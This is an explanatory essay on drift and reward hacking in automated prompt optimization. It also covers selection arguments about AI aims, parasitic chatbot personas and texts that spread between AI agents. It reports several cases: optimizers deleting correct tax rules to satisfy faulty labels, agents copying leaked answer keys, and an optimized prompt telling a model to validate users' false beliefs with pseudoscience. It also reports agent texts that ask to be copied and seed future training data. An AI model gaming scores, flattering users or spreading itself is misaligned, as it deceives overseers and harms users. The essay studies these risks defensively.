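A prompt states its own task, so an optimizer model that sees only the latest version has more information about the task than Javaji and colleagues' models had when working on a program. It can still lose details that earlier rewrites dropped. This is one reason Promptbreeder occasionally returns to the problem description.

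### Losses that add up

Long prompts resemble the documents that Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used to test 19 models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They collected real documents from 52 professional fields and paired each editing task with its reverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again, so a perfect model would restore the original. They scored how much of the content was intact, out of 100. After 20 edits, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had fallen to 80.9 from 96.8 after the first two, and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5. An average loss of about 1% per edit would produce roughly Gemini's final score ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$).

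The damage consisted mostly of a few severe errors. The four models that tried tools for targeted edits scored about six points lower with them on average. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. All 19 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and splitting a ledger is a more drastic edit than adding a rule to a prompt, so the shop can expect smaller losses per edit. However, a long optimization run may contain more edits.

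Lessons that an agent writes for itself can also get worse as it revises them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 keep notes on 19 visual puzzles that it had already solved without notes. The model revised the notes after each puzzle and received the correct solutions as it went. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

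The real drop is probably smaller, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, which made its starting accuracy look perfect. In ten repeat runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision. Of the causes Zhang and colleagues identified, the most relevant to prompts is that the model generalized a lesson and dropped the conditions under which it applied. In the shop, "file a double charge under billing even if the message mentions a parcel" might shrink to "file charges under billing". Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.5, free to manage its own notes, rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps.

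### Drift that levels off

Repeated rewriting doesn't always lead further and further away. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far a model's behaviour in a conversation departs from that of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, given the same history. At turn $t$, the departure is

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\Vert\, p_t)$$

where $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 give to each possible next token. $D_t$ is zero when the two agree exactly. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, including exactly three bullet points and an academic tone, while new requests pushed the other way, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. $D_t$ didn't keep growing. It fluctuated around a level that differed from model to model.

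The researchers estimated that level by fitting the line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$ and finding the point where the expected change is zero, $-a/b$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, giving a level of 20.4. Reminders of the rules on two of the turns lowered it to 17.6. But for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. In simulated customer conversations, reminders reduced the average departure by 6% to 12% for all three models.

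Dongre and colleagues read the negative slope $b$ as a force that pulls a drifting model back, but a simpler explanation is that each turn's departure was an independent draw around an average $\mu$. The expected change from $D_t$ would then be $\mu - D_t$, a line with a slope of −1. Three of the six fitted slopes are within 0.05 of −1. The results show that drift stayed bounded for eight turns, but not whether anything pulled it back.

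The models in this study had access to their original rules throughout, whereas Javaji and colleagues' models did not have access to their original problems. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests a simple precaution for prompt optimizers of showing the optimizer model the author's original text in every round. Drift that levels off can still do harm, because if the shop's prompt settles into a form without the "unclear" line, the line stays lost.

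### When the score points the wrong way

In the vocabulary case, an optimizer changed how the prompt made answers look by filling explanations with a judge's favoured terms. Wahi describes two other cases from his production systems in which optimizers removed parts of the prompt's content.

In one case, the program that turned human reviewers' feedback into labels had a bug. It labelled a contract clause compliant whenever a particular string was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent being optimized correctly reported that one agreement lacked tax clauses required by the law of its jurisdiction, but the evaluator counted this as a false alarm. To fix the supposed error, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

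Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, fed their optimizer wrong answers and usually saw little harm. These may have been too arbitrary for the optimizer model to turn into a rule. In Wahi's case, the prompt already contained rules that contradicted the label, so deleting them was an obvious edit. More generally, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, found that corrupted feedback can steer an optimizer.

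The other case came from an early prototype in which the optimizer rewrote the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The program kept whichever instructions brought the ratings closest to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with the placeholder "[...Core Rubrics...]", and the judge then wrote prose without ratings. The scoring program couldn't read it, and an error-handling routine silently entered a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the program promoted the prompt without a rubric, which a human audit caught.

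A judge that always answers 3 can score better than one that reads the programs, because the middle of the scale is never far from any rating. If people rate four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a lenient judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 5, the lenient judge is off by 1.5 points on average and the constant 3 by 0.5. Wahi doesn't explain where the placeholder came from. Language models often abbreviate passages that are supposed to stay the same, so it may have been the optimizer model's shorthand for keeping the rubric. If so, the optimizer removed the rubric by accident, and the damaged prompt survived because the scoring was faulty.

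*Learning from Prompt itself* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which aims to control drift, contains a milder example. For questions about counting text in images, the third version of the prompt was "Output the exact number as a numeral without any additional explanation." It scored 28.83 out of 100 with a language-model grader. The seventh version, which scored 67.89, had instructions to match one of the "specified target options" and to align with "the scoring rules". It no longer required a numeral, and its worked example listed "2", "two" and "twice" as the answer. For someone who needed numerals for a spreadsheet, the higher-scoring prompt would have been worse.

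### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of whether a prompt still asks for the same thing is how similar its wording is to the original. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, use such a measure to limit edits to users' questions for small models. They define the drift between a prompt $x$ and its rewrite $x'$ as

$$D(x, x') = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(x, x')$$

and reject any edit whose drift exceeds a limit. They also cap the new prompt at 2.4 times the original length, check that names, numbers and quotations survive, and leave a prompt alone if it already looks good. With Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 63.7% to 66.0%. EvoPrompt, OPRO and another search method all lowered it, to between 48.8% and 59.8%. These methods had to use the same small model as their optimizer and added thousands of tokens to the prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate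 the benefit of limiting drift.

Similar wording is a poor guide to similar meaning. If the shop's prompt has 200 words and the "unclear" sentence has 12, deleting the sentence leaves 94% of the words in place. A faithful rewrite that turns the prompt into a list of definitions might keep only half of them. A rule that at least 80% of the words must stay would accept the harmful deletion and reject the faithful rewrite. Laban and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which 200 grams of butter becomes 800. They compare documents' content with a separate program for each of their 52 fields, because general similarity measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

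A checklist tests the content more directly. The prompt's author lists the requirements, and after each rewrite a person or a model checks that every one is still there. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives a reason to keep the list separate from the text being rewritten. In one test, models that condensed an agent's working notes kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints, but extracting the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most of them. The survey also describes notes that kept a claim but lost the restrictions on its use, which happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A checklist entry that reads "mentions refunds" would miss the loss of a restriction on refunds.

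A checklist can confirm that a prompt contains a rule, but that doesn't guarantee the target model will obey it. Wahi's agent kept trying to open files in a setting without file tools, which made four test cases time out. The optimizer added an instruction not to do this, but placed it below an older, more emphatic instruction to read a reference file, and two of the four cases still timed out. Nearly the same text fixed all four when it was placed above the older instruction and marked as taking priority.

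Tests that the optimizer never sees measure behaviour, so they can detect a rule that is present but ineffective. Chen and colleagues use a related measure, computed on labelled examples. If $S_{t-1}$ is the set of examples that the previous prompt got right, and $F_t$ is the set of those that the new prompt gets wrong, then

$$\mathrm{Drift}(t) = \frac{|F_t|}{|S_{t-1}|}$$

Chen and colleagues' program stops when drift passes 10%. If the shop's old prompt got 40 messages right and the new one misfiles four of them, drift is exactly 10%. Comparing each prompt only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If a prompt loses 5% of its successes in each of ten rounds, drift never reaches the limit, but the prompt could lose about 40% of what it originally got right if later rounds repaired none of the losses. Comparing it with the seed prompt would reveal this. Chen and colleagues report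 no drift figures, so it isn't clear how often their limit took effect.

The measures fail in different places:

| Change to the shop's prompt | Similarity of wording | Checklist of requirements | Tests the optimizer never sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The "unclear" line disappears | Misses it | Detects it | Detect it only if some messages are unclear |
| All the rules stay, in new words | Raises a false alarm | Accepts it | Accept it |
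| A rule stays, but another overrides it | Misses it | Misses it | Detect it if the rule matters in some test |
| A correct rule goes because the labels are wrong | Misses it | Detects it if the author listed the rule | Miss it if their labels have the same fault |

The shop could combine the last two measures by writing a few test messages for each item on the checklist. Pruning a prompt calls for the same precaution. None of the measures covers a requirement the author never thought to write down.

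### Safeguards and their record

Wahi's later system, PROCTOR, divides the work so that no component can both write a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, another drafts a patch, which is a small set of edits, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the text of the patch. None of them has tools. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies patches. It applies a patch $p$ to the prompt $S$ only if

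$$M(p) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad T(p) = 1$$

and keeps it only if

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S)$$

$M(p)$ is 1 if the patch passes a set of mechanical checks, and $T(p)$ is 1 if the Teacher approves. $R$ is the share of training cases passed, and $S \oplus p$ is the patched prompt. A patch that fails the mechanical checks is rejected even if the Teacher approves it, because a persuasive explanation can sway a model but not a program that counts edits. The last condition accepts ties, so a patch that deletes the shop's "unclear" line would pass it if no training message was unclear.

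Some mechanical checks cap each patch at two edited instructions and one new example, or up to five edits when the prompt needs restructuring. These caps slow drift and make each change easier to review, but a single edit can still delete a tax rule. A cap on total length can also cause losses. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) tracks a user's favourite skincare brand in an agent's summary, which a recent model, GPT-6 Luna, rewrote after every session. As the summary grew, the line naming the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. Then the summaries began to exceed their word limit, the program cut them from the end, and the line was gone within five sessions.

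Another check confirms that the patched prompt still loads and that its declared output format hasn't changed. It protects good prompts as well as blocking bad ones. One of Wahi's rewrites asked for a list where the scoring program expected a different structure, and the program crashed even though the answers were right. A format check can't detect a change of content within the same format. Another, simpler fix in the placeholder case was to count an unreadable answer as a failure instead of entering a 3.

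PROCTOR holds out some cases and never shows them to the models that write and review patches. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi regards this as the only result that supports a claim of generalization, but the held-out gain amounts to only two more cases passed. Seven of the ten sets have no held-out cases because PROCTOR holds out none from sets of fewer than 20.

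Wahi uses the term "canary" for a test case that no honest system can pass. The idea came from a mistake in a contract case, whose answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents with file access found the stored answer keys, copied from them, and scored 47 out of 47, including the impossible case. Without file access, the same agent scored 68.1%. A perfect score on a test that includes a canary therefore suggests that answers have leaked. A canary would probably also expose a prompt that had picked up the canary's answer from feedback. But it detects only leaked answers, and a prompt can drift far from its author's intention without any leak.

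Across about fifty rounds of optimization on the ten sets, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals:

| Event | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The training score fell after a patch, so the system undid it | 6 |
| A patch told the target model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| A patch added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| An agent passed the impossible case | 1 |

The Teacher had approved all six patches that the system later undid, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence for rescoring after every change instead of relying on a model's reading of the patch. The other entries are weaker evidence. The two patches rejected for having too many examples may have been good, since they followed the optimizer's own instructions, which allowed three examples where the check allowed one. The placeholder prompt seems out of place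 in a list of automatic rejections, because Wahi writes elsewhere that the selection step promoted it and only a human audit caught it.

Wahi ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the 13 events can't show how many bad prompts the system would have kept without them. The events also don't show how many bad prompts it kept despite the safeguards. The optimizer may also get better at satisfying the Teacher without writing better patches. When the Teacher rejects a patch, the optimizer gets up to three attempts and can use the earlier objections, so a patch that passes on the third attempt may be better or may only fit the Teacher's criteria more closely.

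Having a model compare every patch with the author's list of requirements would add little to the total number of tokens used. In the run on 100 cases, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing took about 15,000 tokens, while testing the prompt took about 45 million.

Without such a list, the patch that deleted the tax rules would probably get through the system. It makes few edits, adds no examples and leaves the output format alone. It also makes the prompt more concise, a quality the Teacher grades. The training score rises, and the score on held-out cases labeled by the same faulty program would rise too. A reviewer who knew which tax clauses the law requires could still notice the deletion, because the system keeps a plain-language summary of every patch.

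## Whether selection can give prompts aims beyond the score

Deleting the tax rules and filling explanations with a judge's favoured vocabulary both raised a score. A more speculative worry is that repeated selection could give a prompt aims that don't raise its score. Suppose the shop optimizes its prompt for replying to customers, and during the run the prompt acquires the line "Where possible, encourage the customer to accept store credit instead of a refund." Nobody at the shop asked for this, and the judge doesn't reward it.

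An aim beyond the score is a goal that an instruction serves consistently, even on inputs where doing so doesn't raise the score. The store-credit line has such an aim if the target model follows it for broken kettles, late parcels and double charges. "Goal" here means only the direction in which the text pushes the target model's behaviour, and doesn't imply that the prompt has desires. The trivia about honey in GEPA's deliberately harmful prompt did damage but had no aim, because it didn't push behaviour in any particular direction.

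### True reward and measured reward

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a notation that helps to separate such aims from reward hacking. For a prompt $p$,

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)], \qquad g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p)$$

Here $x$ is a customer's message and $y$ is the target model's reply. $R$ is how good the reply really is, and $\hat{R}$ is the score that the evaluator gives it. $J$ is therefore the true reward, $\hat{J}$ the measured reward and $g$ the gap between them. (In the earlier formula for biased judges, $J$ stood for the judge's score and $q$ for true quality.)

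Wahi treats a measured reward that rises while the true reward falls as the characteristic sign of trouble, though a hack can also leave the true reward unchanged, as apparently happened in the vocabulary case. A gap between the two rewards isn't always harmful, because a judge that adds 0.1 to every reply's score still ranks the replies correctly. The useful figure is therefore how much the gap has grown since the seed prompt.

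The gap alone can't distinguish a hack from an unscored aim, as these invented figures for the shop show:

| Prompt | Measured reward $\hat{J}$ | True reward $J$ | Gap $g$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Seed plus phrases the judge overrates | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Seed plus the store-credit line | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Both additions create the same gap. The program would keep the flattering phrases because they raise the measured reward, but it would not favor the store-credit line over the seed. If a program keeps such a line anyway, something other than the score must explain it.

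Wahi also describes an example in which a model can give only five answers, with a crude mathematical stand-in for prompt optimization. When the evaluator overrated two rare, poor answers, optimization raised the measured reward from 0.30 to 0.79, and the true reward also rose, from 0.31 to 0.60. When the evaluator overrated the most common answer, which was worthless, the measured reward rose from 0.75 to 0.87 but the true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04. The example used no language model, so the figures only illustrate the logic. A limited search does little harm if it can't reach the answers the evaluator gets wrong, but it does a lot of harm if those answers are close to what the model already does.

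### Why a fixed evaluator gives unscored aims no help

The sceptical argument starts from the fact that the program in the shop's loop copies prompts only for their measured reward. The store-credit line adds nothing to that reward and may lower it slightly by distracting the target model. Suppose the line has no effect, and one prompt in a population of 50 acquires it. All 50 prompts then have equal prospects as far as this line is concerned, so the chance that the whole population eventually descends from the prompt with the line is 1 in 50.

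The argument is stronger for elaborate aims. Selection can build something complicated, such as an eye, because it preserves each small improvement along the way. If an aim that the score doesn't reward needed several matching instructions, selection wouldn't preserve them as they appeared, and each would have to survive by luck. On this view, an optimization run may leave odd sentences in a prompt, but it won't combine them into a plan.

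Some philosophers doubt that AI will evolve selfish traits. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology depends on a feedback loop, because a gene whose effects deceive well leaves more copies. A deployed language model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anybody. A prompt in an optimization run is closer to the biological case, because what it makes the target model do determines how many descendants it leaves. But the evaluator decides which effects are rewarded. Boudry and Friederich observe that one could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as cleverly manipulating breeders with floppy ears, but they find this description gratuitous because the breeders' own taste already explains the ears. By the same reasoning, the evaluator's criteria should explain an optimized prompt.

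The sceptic also argues that staff can read a prompt. A model trained by reinforcement learning stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, but staff can find an instruction about store credit in a prompt and delete it.

### Prompts that state their own exploit

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, tested how readable a bad strategy is when an optimizer has to write it down. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

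- In the first task, half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to answers that followed the hint.
- In the second, simulated users described false or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past, but not with sceptical ones.
- In the third, the target model built chains of words and then criticized its own work. A language model graded the chain after reading the criticism, so admitting a flaw could cost points.

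They also trained models on the same tasks with reinforcement learning and compared them with the GEPA prompts at similar rates of hacking. Most of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack. The trained models mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. The researchers had chosen tasks in which a model can hack without reasoning about it, which probably made the contrast larger than it would be on other tasks.

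The prompt for the second task explicitly instructs the target model to search the user's history for signs of trust. If the user checks advice with doctors or lawyers, the prompt tells the model to reject the user's suspicion and cite psychology. If the user acts on advice without review, it tells the model to treat the suspicion as "objectively true" and cite covert surveillance or quantum mechanics.

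Deleting such passages worked fairly well. When a language model removed only the descriptions of hacking, the measured reward generally fell, the true reward rose and the model using the prompt hacked less. The rest of the prompt contained legitimate advice worth keeping.

Some hacking remained after the deletions because sentences that looked harmless still caused it. In the task with hints, some hints were fake grading scripts, and a prompt describing the target model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the task about beliefs, a list of recommended jargon, including "quantum" and "surveillance", tended to bring back the pseudoscience. Wahi argues more generally that being able to read a prompt doesn't make its effects clear. Biddulph and Carroll think a person reading carefully could probably spot these remnants.

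A prompt also doesn't need to mention anything the target model already does. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often left out the self-criticism before any optimization, so GEPA had nothing to add. An aim that the target model already had would be absent from the prompt for the same reason.

In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so the prompts may not capture everything the trained models learned. Commenters on the work asked what the prompts miss, and one suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained and prompted models to find out. Another suggestion was to repeat the search from different random starting points to see whether the same exploit turns up each time.

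All three tasks concern reward hacking, where the bad instruction helped the program's score, so they are only indirect evidence about unscored aims. They suggest that GEPA's optimizer model usually writes its strategies plainly when nothing discourages it.

Inspection could become such a discouragement if it were part of the loop. Wahi distinguishes adapting to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which people repair the evaluator and later optimization responds to the repair. Suppose the shop deletes every suspicious passage and then continues the search from the cleaned prompt. Only the exploits the reviewer overlooked would keep earning reward, so after enough rounds selection would favour exploits in innocent-looking wording, even if no model had tried to hide anything. This is an inference, because Biddulph and Carroll cleaned their prompts only after the search had ended. They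 also propose using readable prompts to find exploits and then fix the reward, which avoids the problem.

### Ways an unscored aim could get in

The sceptical argument shows that selection doesn't favour an unscored aim, but prompts could still acquire one. The aim could appear alongside something useful in the same prompt, serve as a means to a higher score, or come from the optimizer model's own tendencies.

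The frank prompt about users' beliefs contains a small example of the first kind. It opens by telling the target model how to "maximize reward". Biddulph and Carroll's method for shortening prompts, which removes the parts that don't contribute to the reward, dropped that sentence. So the search had kept a statement of purpose that apparently didn't raise the reward, much as chain letters kept their riders. The optimizer model probably picked up the phrase from its own instructions. The phrase may have had no effect, but a target model that took it seriously might look for reward where nobody had intended any.

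The exemption for satire in Promptbreeder's hate speech prompt, which nobody had requested, may be another case.

An aim can also begin as a way to raise the score and then apply more widely than the scoring does. Suppose the judge prefers replies that offer to follow up, and the optimizer model summarizes this as "Your purpose is to keep every customer in contact with the shop." This instruction raises the score on replies to complaints. But a target model that takes it literally will also apply it to a customer who asks to close an account and receive no more messages, which the judge would not reward. Optimizer models often have instructions to prefer general rules to narrow ones. This sensibly discourages copying single examples, but a general statement of purpose covers more unscored cases than a narrow rule does.

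The optimizer model's habits seem the likeliest source. If it tends to add lines of a certain kind, selection doesn't need to favour them. Let $u$ be the chance that a rewrite adds the store-credit line to a prompt without it, and $v$ the chance that a rewrite drops the line from a prompt that has it. If the score ignores the line, the probability that a prompt contains it after $t$ rewrites is

$$s_t = \frac{u}{u+v}\left[1-(1-u-v)^t\right]$$

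With $u = 0.02$ and $v = 0.005$, the probability is 43% after 30 rewrites and approaches 80% in a very long run. With $u = 0.0005$ and $v = 0.05$, it never reaches 1%. The 1-in-50 chance doesn't change this, because a population of 50 also gives the line 50 times as many opportunities to appear. The level the probability approaches is an attractor, like those in the chains of rewritten texts, and depends entirely on the optimizer model.

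In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve texts that AI agents would adopt and pass on to other agents, then had the same model write texts without selection. The evolved texts shared odd themes that had little to do with their subject matter. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the unselected texts and 99% of the evolved ones, and talk of resonance and echoes in 29% and 22%. So these themes came mostly from the model's writing habits rather than from selection.

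Selection made some difference, since the theme of an inevitable coming unity fell from 50% to 14%. The wording of the request also mattered, since only 53% of the unselected texts mentioned consciousness or persistence after the researchers removed language that might suggest such themes.

Corrupted feedback of the kind that Zhao and colleagues studied could supply an aim as well.

The optimizer model also reads the prompt and decides which lines to keep. Suppose a prompt acquired the sentence "Never shorten or remove any of these rules." The sentence would not raise the prompt's score, but it might make the optimizer model less likely to delete the lines around it, which would lower $v$. Lowering $v$ from 0.005 to 0.001 raises the long-run probability of the store-credit line from 80% to 95%. Over 30 rewrites, the probability rises only from 43% to 45%, so the sentence would matter mainly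 in very long runs. None of the optimized prompts described earlier contains such a sentence. The closest thing is SAGE's instruction to keep all existing rules, which people wrote into the meta-prompt.

### Selection among mutation-prompts

Promptbreeder's mutation-prompts are harder for the sceptic to dismiss. The evaluator never scores them directly, so a trait can spread among them by helping its lineage survive, even if it doesn't lead to better task-prompts.

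Selection could plausibly favour caution, for example. Suppose a unit's task-prompts score 80% in a population that averages 70%. A cautious mutation-prompt changes only a word or two, and the offspring still score about 80%. A bold one makes larger changes, and its offspring score 84% one time in five and 65% otherwise. In the next tournament, the cautious offspring will usually beat an average rival and the bold offspring will usually lose, so over a short run selection favours mutation-prompts that change little. Over a longer run, the occasional offspring that score 84% could spread through the population, along with the bold mutation-prompt that produced them.

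A tendency to avoid changes would be an unscored aim in a weak sense, because it would protect existing text regardless of its quality. Nobody has reported this effect in Promptbreeder. Fernando and colleagues counted how often each mutation-prompt improved a task-prompt, which would miss a mutation-prompt that spread by doing no harm. A test could record how much each mutation-prompt changes the text and check whether the changes shrink over a run.

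### The argument from natural selection

The best-known version of the worry concerns whole AI systems. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, because there are many AIs, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves mainly towards relatives or where others can return the favour, and Hendrycks expects neither condition to hold for AIs far more capable than people. Digital generations are also much shorter than biological ones. He therefore expects advanced AIs to evolve towards selfishness and dominance.

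*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, calls any trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to interpret.

Boudry and Friederich accept that Lewontin's conditions hold but object that Hendrycks's argument changes the meaning of natural selection halfway through. Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition that covers dog breeding, and in an appendix he treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. But his expectation that selection produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which compete without a breeder selecting them for docility.

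Boudry and Friederich point out that this objection doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might want lethal AI. They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness to be selected. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the scenario can't explain where the selfishness came from. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be a grave danger if they copied themselves and competed without human control. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents for this reason.

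Müller and colleagues put more weight on that scenario. They argue from decades of experiments with digital organisms that when nobody controls copying, selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

In the shop's loop, a "selfish" trait is one that gets a prompt copied, and the program copies high-scoring prompts. Hendrycks's argument therefore predicts reward hacking, for which there is plenty of evidence, but not aims that don't raise the score. The worry about an AI that figures out what its selectors are doing doesn't apply to a page of text. It could apply to the optimizer model, but then selection on prompts wouldn't have produced the aim, because the model already had it.

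The prediction changes if readers decide what to copy, because a text that persuades them to pass it on, as chain letters did, then has an advantage whatever else it does.

### Persona seeds

Texts of this kind began to circulate among chatbot users in 2025. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes chatbot personas, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, that often talked about spirals and recursion and claimed to be self-aware. Almost no such cases appeared before January, and they became much more common around the start of April. Users reported that their AI had "awakened", posted its manifestos on Reddit and sometimes started online communities for such personas.

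Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on the newer ChatGPT 5, they produced such a persona about half the time. "Spores" are longer files that define a particular persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another model. Many of the manifestos were also explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, the personas started projects like these in about 30% of cases.

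Lopez found the cases by searching hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts by hand. These cases establish that the seeds exist and that people passed them on, but not how fast they spread or which wordings spread best. There is no dated archive of seeds to compare with VanArsdale's letters.

Seeds fit the chain-letter model in some respects. People choose whether to share them, and a pasted seed keeps its exact wording. But much of the similarity between personas may not come from copying. Lopez reports that some users were upset to find what they thought were their private insights in other people's posts, which suggests that the chatbots were producing the same themes independently. The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues supports this explanation, since a model with no seed to copy from wrote about similar themes. Sperber's redrawn star is a human example of similarity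 without copying.

A commenter on Lopez's post raised a different objection, comparing the account to a description of Christianity that treats scripture as a text infecting its hosts and never mentions what Christians believe. People may share seeds because they think a conscious being needs their help, and if they were right, sharing would be reasonable. Another commenter answered that the variants that spread will claim to be conscious whether or not they are. The first replied that a theory of spread still has to explain why such claims persuade people. Both points seem right. Selection explains why persuasive claims become common, but psychology is needed to explain which claims are persuasive.

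*Persona Parasitology*, an essay that extends Lopez's biological comparison, argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that harms its users as it spreads. Similarly, a prompt's stated good intentions are weak evidence about why the prompt has survived.

The essay also predicts that harm will depend on the route of transmission. A persona in a long private relationship can last only if its user stays well enough to keep coming back. One that spreads through public posts depends on the user only until they post, and texts passed between AIs face no selection against harming people. If selection is strong, distinct strains should have appeared by late 2026, and the essay would count continued uniformity as evidence against its view. Testing this would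 take a dated collection of seeds, sorted by where people shared them. The essay expects features that help transmission, such as seeking continuity, to stay stable, and decorative features, such as alchemical symbols, to change.

### Texts that agents pass to one another

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested something close to that last prediction with AI agents. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one had instructions to spread an idea. In the other, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could spread further only if an agent had saved it in a file. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to AI dominance over people.

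A text spreads through such a network under the same condition as a luck letter. If each carrier meets $k$ new agents and converts a share $p$ of them, the number of new carriers per carrier is

$$R = kp$$

and the text spreads when $R$ is above 1. An idea that converts half of the agents it meets needs only slightly more than two meetings per carrier.

Some ideas changed greatly as they spread but kept spreading at about the same rate. Agents reworded the message, mixed it with their existing instructions and shifted it towards what they found more acceptable. In one chain, agents dropped the position on rights from a text about the rights of AI systems, but they still addressed the next agent and asked it to do the same. Bennett and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in chain letters.

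The researchers then selected for texts that both spread and kept their original idea. Many of the successful texts asked for exact copying, which stopped the drift. This agrees with the chain-letter model, in which selection can preserve a message only if the copies are faithful. The experiment shows that such texts are possible, but it is weaker evidence that they would arise without deliberate selection, because the score rewarded keeping the idea. Longer runs did give some sign of texts adapting without help.

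When agents decided what to pass on and nothing rewarded keeping the original idea, the request to pass the text on was the part most likely to last. Selection can give a prompt the aim of being copied without anyone scoring it, because the texts that get copied are the ones that remain. Other aims lasted only if they helped the text get copied or were in passages that agents copied word for word.

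Spread was easy to stop, at least in these experiments. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even to texts that the researchers had evolved to overcome the warning. Warned agents often persuaded carriers to remove the text. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models refused to take part. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on, whereas the deadlines in luck letters had helped people remember.

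Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers a test outside the laboratory. Within three weeks it had over 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments, according to *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026). Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts there to start self-spreading texts but no sign of a very successful one. In their local imitation of the site, their evolutionary method failed to produce a text that spread well through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the text.

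Moltbook is also a poor example of agents choosing freely what to copy. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as carrying out instructions that people configured, and notes that ordinary programs may have written some posts. The site's ranking system and feeds determine which instructions an agent encounters. Selection there depends partly on the agents and partly on the site's designers, so it lies between breeding and natural selection.

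*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* reaches a similar conclusion about learning. Individual agents have no lasting social memory, and their apparent learning from others is mostly a response to the text in front of them. The platform still changes, because agents reuse and transform one another's text.

Posts about memory and continuity are common on the site. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports agents expressing worry about the "void between sessions" and scheduling tasks to keep themselves from going dormant. This does not establish selection for self-preservation, because language models write about persistence without any selection, and agents that lose their memory between sessions have practical reasons to discuss it. Showing selection would require evidence that posts on this theme produce more copies than other posts, and that the copies keep the wording.

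The shop could combine both kinds of selection without noticing if its agents leave notes for one another and the optimizer model reads those notes when it rewrites the shop's prompt. The evaluator would still choose between prompts, but the agents would already have chosen which sentences reach the optimizer model. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a text spread much better when it was in the file that agents load as instructions at the start of every session than when it was in an ordinary file. The shop would therefore do well to let only staff change that file, and to treat the agents' notes as evidence about customers' messages, not as instructions.
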